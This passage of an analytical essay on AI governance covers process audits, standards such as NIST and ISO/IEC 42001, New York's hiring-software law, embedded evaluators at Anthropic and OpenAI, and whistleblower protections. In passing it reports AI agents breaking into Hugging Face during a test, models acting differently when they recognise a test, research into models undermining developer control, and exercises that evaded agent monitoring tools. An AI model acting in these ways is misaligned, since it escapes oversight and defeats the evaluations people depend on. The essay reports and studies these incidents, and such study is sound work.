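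The auditors also asked how developers had collected and cleaned their data, but neither they nor AstraZeneca could always find out when a system came from a supplier. The call-centre operator, which bought its hiring tool, would have the same difficulty unless its contract included a right to inspect. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies strict rules only to the systems it builds itself, it may outsource its risky projects.

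The prospect of the audit led managers to talk to their teams about the principles, and business units to set up procedures to show that they followed them. But some parts of the company had not heard of the document explaining how to apply the principles. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became safer, and conclude that a process audit without technical tests cannot establish what effects a system will have over time. Because AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate and three of its staff helped to write a follow-up, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), the study's criticisms are more convincing than its praise.

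### Standards, laws and who checks

AstraZeneca chose its own standard and auditor. Several public schemes now provide a standard, but they differ in whether anyone outside the organisation checks compliance.

The most influential American scheme, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, groups the work into four functions, which are govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out a system's context and risks), measure (test and track those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). The framework is voluntary, and nobody inspects the organisations that use it. Its content also depends partly on politics. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for comment, called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework, which keeps the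 same four functions. American agencies now use "super intelligence" for ordinary AI as well, so the draft is not limited to superhuman machines.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a management system, a documented set of policies, roles and regular reviews for all of an organisation's AI work. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains that the organisation must assess how its systems affect people, particularly after major changes, and must carry out internal audits. The organisation can also choose to pay for a certificate. The certification company DQS describes this process as an independent audit in two stages, followed by periodic checks. According to iTeh Standards, a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers, including how they suspend or withdraw a certificate. The certificate applies to the management system, so the maker of the hiring tool could hold one while its tool rejected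 people who had been ill.

The EU's AI Act makes this kind of work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against metrics set in advance. It must also run a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after release, and state which managers and staff are responsible for what. For hiring software, the provider checks its own compliance before sale and needs no outside auditor, although authorities can demand its records later.

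None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

An impact assessment is a written account of whom a system could affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. It can be part of a larger scheme, as it is in ISO/IEC 42001 and the first stage of Raji and colleagues' audit framework, or a separate legal duty. The AI Act will require public bodies that use high-risk systems, and some private users such as lenders that score people's credit, to assess the impact on fundamental rights. A private call-centre operator would not have to do so. An assessment is most useful before the developers have settled on a target,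 while the target is still easy to change.

American banks can expect closer checks, because the federal bank regulator OCC (2026) has issued a framework for its examiners to use in reviewing AI systems. It covers a system's purpose, testing, documentation and internal audit, in uses such as credit decisions and customer service. The examiners come from outside the bank, which cannot choose or refuse them.

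| Scheme | What it asks for | Compulsory? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | No | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system, with impact assessments and internal audits | No | Internal auditors, and a certifier if the organisation wants a certificate |
| Impact assessment | An account of likely effects on people | Sometimes | Usually the organisation that writes it |
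| EU AI Act, for hiring software | Risk and quality management, tests and records | From December 2027 | The provider before sale; authorities may check later |
| OCC framework | Purpose, testing, documentation and internal audit | Banks must answer to their examiners | Government examiners |

In every scheme except the last, the organisation is the main judge of its own process unless it pays for a certificate. An employer choosing between two hiring tools should therefore ask who checked each vendor's process and what they were allowed to see, as well as which standard the vendor follows.

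### Auditing frontier developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot judge the safety of companies developing the most advanced models from public information, and that these companies should not be left to assess their own safety. They propose that independent auditors with secure access to confidential material check the companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards.

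They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and how its managers make safety decisions. An audit that covered only released products would not have examined the arrangements that failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The hiring tool's auditors made a similar mistake when they bypassed the file reader, because they tested one part of the tool and drew conclusions about the whole.

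Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

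The proposal also addresses two weaknesses of ordinary process audits. A finding can become misleading within days if the company changes its model, so each report would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they no longer apply. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them, so the proposal would limit companies' ability to shop around for lenient auditors, require waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and create a body to oversee auditors, like the one for auditors of American listed companies. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work from the plan. I don't think this justifies rejecting it, but the oversight body should be set up early.

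### When a sound process produces a harmful system

The main objection to these audits is that a company can follow every step and still release something harmful, as the second version of the hiring tool showed. This has happened even in aviation, where procedures are far stricter. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. Raji and colleagues mention these accidents in a passage that otherwise praises aerospace, and add that competing business interests can weaken safety standards.

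Paperwork can also replace judgement. A developer who has to complete a form for every release soon learns which answers get the release approved, and the form then shows only that she knows those answers. Mökander and Floridi think this is likely wherever staff see no connection between an audit and their daily work. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that audits tended to lack measures of success, so auditors may not notice the problem. It also found that audits tended to lack reports to outsiders and to involve the people affected little.

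Supporters of process audits reply that this argument applies only to bad audits. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions and want checklists tied to failures that have happened. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, and one of them said that the most useful information came from following up the answers. Modest evidence supports the idea that good prompts make developers think. In *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) gave 14 staff of a large technology company a tool containing 22 guidelines and found that it encouraged them to reflect on ethical questions early in development. The study relied on interviews, which can't show whether the staff later built anything differently.

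The reply is a good argument against abandoning process audits, because outcome tests miss problems that only knowledge of the design can reveal. It does not justify relying on documents and interviews alone, and a buyer who is offered such an audit as proof that a product is safe should also ask for test results. Asking better questions in an audit also doesn't help if nobody acts on the answers.

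## Do audits change what companies build?

The clearest case of an audit changing AI products began with *Gender Shades*, the audit of facial analysis systems mentioned earlier, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They tested how well three commercial systems could tell men's faces from women's, and named the suppliers: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' systems again in August 2018. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

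| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, while Amazon and Kairos, which had not received the publicity, still did badly. This suggests that the publicity drove the improvement. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, and IBM was not far ahead of Kairos even after its update.

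A later audit suggests that the named companies' improvement was real but narrow. It used different photographs, which helps rule out the possibility that the companies had only tuned their systems to the first set. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). By then Amazon had also been publicly audited and had released a new version of its system. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups when guessing gender was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19 for Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited. For age, which the earlier audits had not covered, Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. The two companies seem to have fixed mainly what the auditors had measured, although age is also harder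 to guess than gender.

Withdrawing a system may be a better correction than improving its score. Raji and colleagues pointed out that software that sorts people into men and women can harm transgender people even when it works as intended. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender and age predictions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outside researchers and Twitter's own team both found that the software Twitter used to crop timeline photographs favoured white faces, and that Twitter stopped using it for most images.

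### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) required more access than the face analysis audits because it relied on a hospital's patient records. It examined commercial software that helped American hospitals and insurers choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated cost as a stand-in for illness.

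A score based on cost works badly if some people receive less care than they need. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

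The software's maker repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same fault. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the company could repair the fault, but weaker evidence that patients benefited. The 84% comes from recalculating scores on past records. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how many hospitals adopted the new score or whether more Black patients who were sick then got help. The study does show why access matters. The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so testing those predictions would have revealed as little as testing the call-centre tool's predictions of attendance.

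### New York City's law on hiring software

Researchers chose to do these audits, and the companies chose to respond. New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen job applicants must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it. The auditor works out an impact ratio for each group:

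*impact ratio = share of the group selected ÷ share of the most-selected group selected*

If a tool picks 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using a tool that scores 0.7. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability. The call-centre tool that rejected people who had been ill would have scored at least 0.94 for each sex and each ethnic group taken separately.

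Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might be ignoring the law, use no such software, or have decided that the law did not cover its software. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true.

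Employers could decide that they were exempt because the city defined the software narrowly. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A recruiter who considers the score alongside a CV and an interview can plausibly claim to do none of these, and the employer does not have to tell anyone that it has decided it is exempt.

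An employer with poor results has the most reason to use this exit, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. Published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. The employer also has some control over the evidence. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit may leave out certain periods of past data if the summary discloses this, and the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of demographic groups and the reliability of the data among the difficulties. They sell software for these audits, so they know the practical problems well but also gain if more cities copy the law.

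The law allows large fines. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and $1,500 for later ones, so a year of ignoring the law could cost a company more than half a million dollars. But the city hardly looked for violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible city department relied on complaints and had received only two. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases.

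### Polluting factories and dangerous workplaces

The best evidence on who should hire the auditor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories must send the regulator an independent audit every year. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, much as New York employers do. No comparable trial has randomly assigned AI companies to different kinds of audit.

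Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with 473 of these factories, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, chosen at random, the experiment changed four things:

- The organisers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the chimneys again, to check the auditors' readings.
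- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for soot and other particles, when the true figure was 59%, and suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest factories made most of the reduction.

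The trial introduced all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved less if nobody had checked the readings. Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity and water, which gave factories a reason to care about an honest report. No American regulator has such powers over an employer whose hiring software has an impact ratio of 0.7.

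More inspections do not necessarily reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports a trial in which Gujarat's regulator inspected a random group of factories about twice as often as usual. Those factories complied only slightly more, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme polluters, and the extra, randomly assigned inspections found fewer of them than the inspections the regulator chose itself.

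Random inspections worked better in California, where inspectors can fine an employer for ordinary hazards and order it to remove them. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the state randomly chose for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs, because employers may record injuries more fully after an inspection. Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that an outside check reduced harm to people.

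Both industries are easier to audit than AI because an inspector can measure soot against a legal limit or see that a machine has no guard. An AI auditor often has to judge whether a test was realistic or a risk acceptable, and can favour a client without writing anything false. The Gujarat result is therefore probably a warning for AI. Auditors there depended on their clients and misreported a number that anyone with the right instrument could check, so AI auditors in the same position are unlikely to be stricter about matters of judgement.

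### What an audit needs in order to work

The strongest evidence is for making auditors independent of the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks audits by their independence. The least independent is a company's review of itself, followed by a review by a second team under the same managers, then an audit by an outside firm that the company pays. The most independent is an audit by someone whom another party appoints and pays, and who has an enforceable right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms today use a firm that the company pays, as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that most proposed audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was.

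An auditor can be financially independent and still share the company's blind spots, for example by using the same AI model to search for faults. If the company misses a fault with probability *a*, the auditor misses it with probability *b*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability

*ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))*

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults escape both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% escape both, which is three times as many. The same arithmetic applies to human auditors who trained in the company's own teams and learned to worry about the same things.

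How much access an auditor needs depends on the fault. Photographs were enough to expose the errors in face analysis, but finding the health algorithm's fault required scores, costs and diagnoses for the same patients. A right to inspect has to cover whatever could contain the fault. Because that is hard to specify in advance, a contract that lists the documents an auditor may see is riskier than one that lists only the documents they may not.

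Publication seems to work best when the auditor controls it. Buolamwini and Gebru published whatever they found and named the companies, but New York employers are left to publish their own results and can avoid doing it. In Gujarat, factories responded even though the audits went to a regulator and not the public. An audit therefore needs to reach someone the company has reason to fear, such as a customer, a journalist or an official.

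It is less certain whether the company must also have a legal duty to correct what the auditor finds. The makers of face analysis software had no such duty and improved their products anyway, probably because the fault was embarrassing, easy to explain and fairly cheap to fix. Companies have less reason to act when a finding is technical, expensive to fix or about a product the public never sees. California's inspectors could order repairs, but no trial has compared the same inspections with and without that power. A reasonable minimum would be to require the company to respond publicly to each finding by a fixed date, either by fixing the problem or by explaining why it has not.

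### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading AI developers let outside assessors work inside their offices. The argument for doing so is that outside testers had often had access only to the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it assesses AI models for a living and had been preparing for this role, but the break-in does support its argument.

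In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
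| Who chose the assessors? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Scope and access | Six people with company laptops, desks and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed topics, with a separate scope for each assessor |
| Can the company stop publication? | No | No, but it can request a delay |
| What can it remove? | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design | Confidential information |
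| Can assessors describe the limits on their work? | Yes, including whether a redaction was justified | Apollo Research has secured this right |

Anthropic's access terms are clearly better than OpenAI's. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, although its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's promise.

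OpenAI's assessors have specific questions to answer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. A narrow scope can produce a thorough answer, but OpenAI could fix the areas its assessors study and miss a problem elsewhere, just as the companies tested in *Saving Face* had improved on gender but not on age. Assessors also need employees to speak freely, and that may be harder at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them says managers objected to how he had communicated with METR.

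Neither arrangement gives assessors the independence that auditors had in the Gujarat trial, because each company chose its own assessors. Money is less of a concern in METR's case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under close access, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic did give METR free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. If these were Anthropic's own models, any blind spots in them could have carried over into the analysis, as in the calculation above.

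Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because even if METR's staff had no social ties to Anthropic's, METR could still lose its access after an unwelcome report. Conflict-of-interest rules would help with the social ties. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of such ties and limits on selling other services to the audited company,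 and OpenAI's pilot includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The first results from Anthropic show the value of access and the drawback of redaction. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, not only the set categories it had announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun in August.

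METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the estimate. The more a company redacts, the more readers have to rely on the assessor's judgement, and the more it matters who chose the assessor. Redaction is sometimes less extensive. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged five redactions by Anthropic acceptable.

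Delayed publication could also weaken OpenAI's pilot, because findings about a model date quickly. A company needs some time to fix a security flaw before anyone describes it publicly. A fixed maximum delay, followed by automatic publication, would give the company that time without letting it hold findings back until interest has faded.

Some evidence suggests that outside review changes what companies write. In May 2026, METR found that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion, and expected the company to publish a revised version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. METR, which had read that version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that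 "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody outside the company could have made that correction without access to the private version.

There is less evidence that assessors change the systems themselves. METR lists two three-week exercises in which its staff tried to get around the tools that monitor AI agents inside a company. One was at Anthropic in March, and the other, with a researcher from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI in October. Both found several previously unknown weaknesses. Repeating the attacks a few months later, along with new ones, would show whether the companies had fixed those weaknesses and whether they had fixed any others.

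## When does whistleblowing prevent harm, and who is protected?

METR could look inside Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in. Employees are already inside, so they see test results before anyone else does and know about near misses that never appear in a report. For some AI risks, nobody outside the company may know enough to raise the alarm.

American law lets AI companies keep a lot to themselves, which makes insiders more important. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the incident exposes data, affects investors or harms consumers. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to tell the state about incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovering them, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). But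 a company can report only what its staff have noticed and passed on.

OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face, so insiders don't always know first. But *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) cites another incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had not disclosed such incidents as fast as it would have liked. Turner and his co-authors have an interest here, since some of them help AI whistleblowers for a living, but the delay shows that a company can know about an incident for weeks before the public does.

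### From a warning to a repair

Suppose an engineer discovers in May that her company's supposedly sealed test environment for AI agents has a route to the internet. The company plans a large test in July. To prevent an accident, she has to realise that the route is dangerous and that nobody else is dealing with it, decide that reporting it is worth the risk to her career, and find someone to tell. That person has to understand the problem, believe her, and be able to close the route or postpone the test before July.

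Laws against retaliation can protect people who report harm, but they don't require anyone to act on the report. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how a warning can fail for this reason. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. Palmen had the expertise and had told the right people, but nobody had to respond to her memo.

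A public warning gets more attention, though it may not lead to a repair either. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that he was worried about AI escaping human control. No single repair at Anthropic would settle a worry that broad, and it may need a law. The engineer with the leaky test environment has a narrower problem that her own managers could fix in a day, so she would normally do better to start with them.

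### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to share it, and use broad confidentiality agreements to stop staff from disclosing it. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories feared did not involve breaking the law.

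They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees have already earned
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

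The fourth is the most contentious, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

The first request came out of a dispute at OpenAI. The company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise it. This goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it also covers opinions and facts that are already public. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, about 85% of his family's wealth.

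Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed by it. The news site Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would release former employees from them, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, credited the company for this but warned that employees might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

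In response to the insiders' letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. A hotline is useful only if staff trust whoever answers it. OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a channel, and a group of senators asked in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office whether OpenAI followed the same rules itself.

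Even without such contracts, an employee who speaks up risks her own money and career to prevent an accident that would mostly harm strangers. If she has $2 million in equity and sees a 10% chance of losing it, her expected loss is $200,000, before counting her salary and her reputation in a small industry. Liability tries to solve a similar problem for companies, but here the person who could prevent the harm loses by doing so.

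Evidence from workplace safety suggests that the financial cost of retaliation affects whether workers report problems. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined changes in American states' unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. When benefits rose, more workers reported safety problems to the regulator. A well-paid AI researcher does not depend on unemployment benefits, but she may depend on equity.

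### OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI has dismissed several people who had raised concerns about safety or security, each time giving a reason other than those concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in 2024, says he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* repeats his account. OpenAI said that his security concerns were not why he lost his job. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Retaliation is hard to disprove in a case like hers, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove it.

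The most prominent case began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each described the dismissal on social media.

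| Employee | Reason the employee reports being given | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He was negotiating limits on hard-to-monitor AI with other companies, told his managers, and removed sensitive details |
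| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had received access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI, by contrast, said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The three researchers also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press, and say the leak damaged their own work.

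Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons not to publish details about its staff, and a safety researcher can mishandle a secret. But the two sides disagree about whether the policies were clear, and that could be checked. Korbak and his colleagues say that OpenAI was working out the rules for the investigation as it went along. If OpenAI published the rules that applied in September, without naming anyone, employees could at least see which conduct it now regards as a reason for dismissal.

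The effect on the employees who stayed may matter more than the three cases. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and the number of internal complaints, like the number of recorded incidents, would be a poor guide. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR joined OpenAI's pilot in November. The dismissed employees asked OpenAI to put in writing how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be sensible even if the company is entirely right about what the three did.

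### Who is protected, and for what

Whistleblowing laws differ in who they cover, what those people may report and to whom, and what a worker can get if her employer punishes her for reporting.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | After retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | A lawsuit, with temporary court orders and legal costs |
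| New York's labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually the supervisor first | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs and sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, applicants, contractors and people who help them | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | Compensation and other remedies under national law; the employer must prove it had another reason |
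| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees; a later version adds contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security | Managers, regulators or Congress | Reinstatement, double lost pay and damages |

SB 53 was the first American state law with protections written for people who work on the most powerful AI models, but it covers few of those people. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), an investigation published by the San Francisco Public Press, found that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Earlier drafts had included contractors and advisers. The engineer who found the leaky test environment might not qualify if her job was maintaining servers rather than assessing risk.

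The danger also has to be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in one teenager at a time would not reach that threshold, however many teenagers used it. Other California law still protects employees who report something illegal, so those left unprotected are mainly employees who report dangers that are legal and less than catastrophic.

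One part of SB 53 addresses what happens after a report. It requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and brief directors on the reports every quarter. A rule like that might have made Palmen's memo harder to bury. Directors can still ignore a briefing, but they could not later deny having been told.

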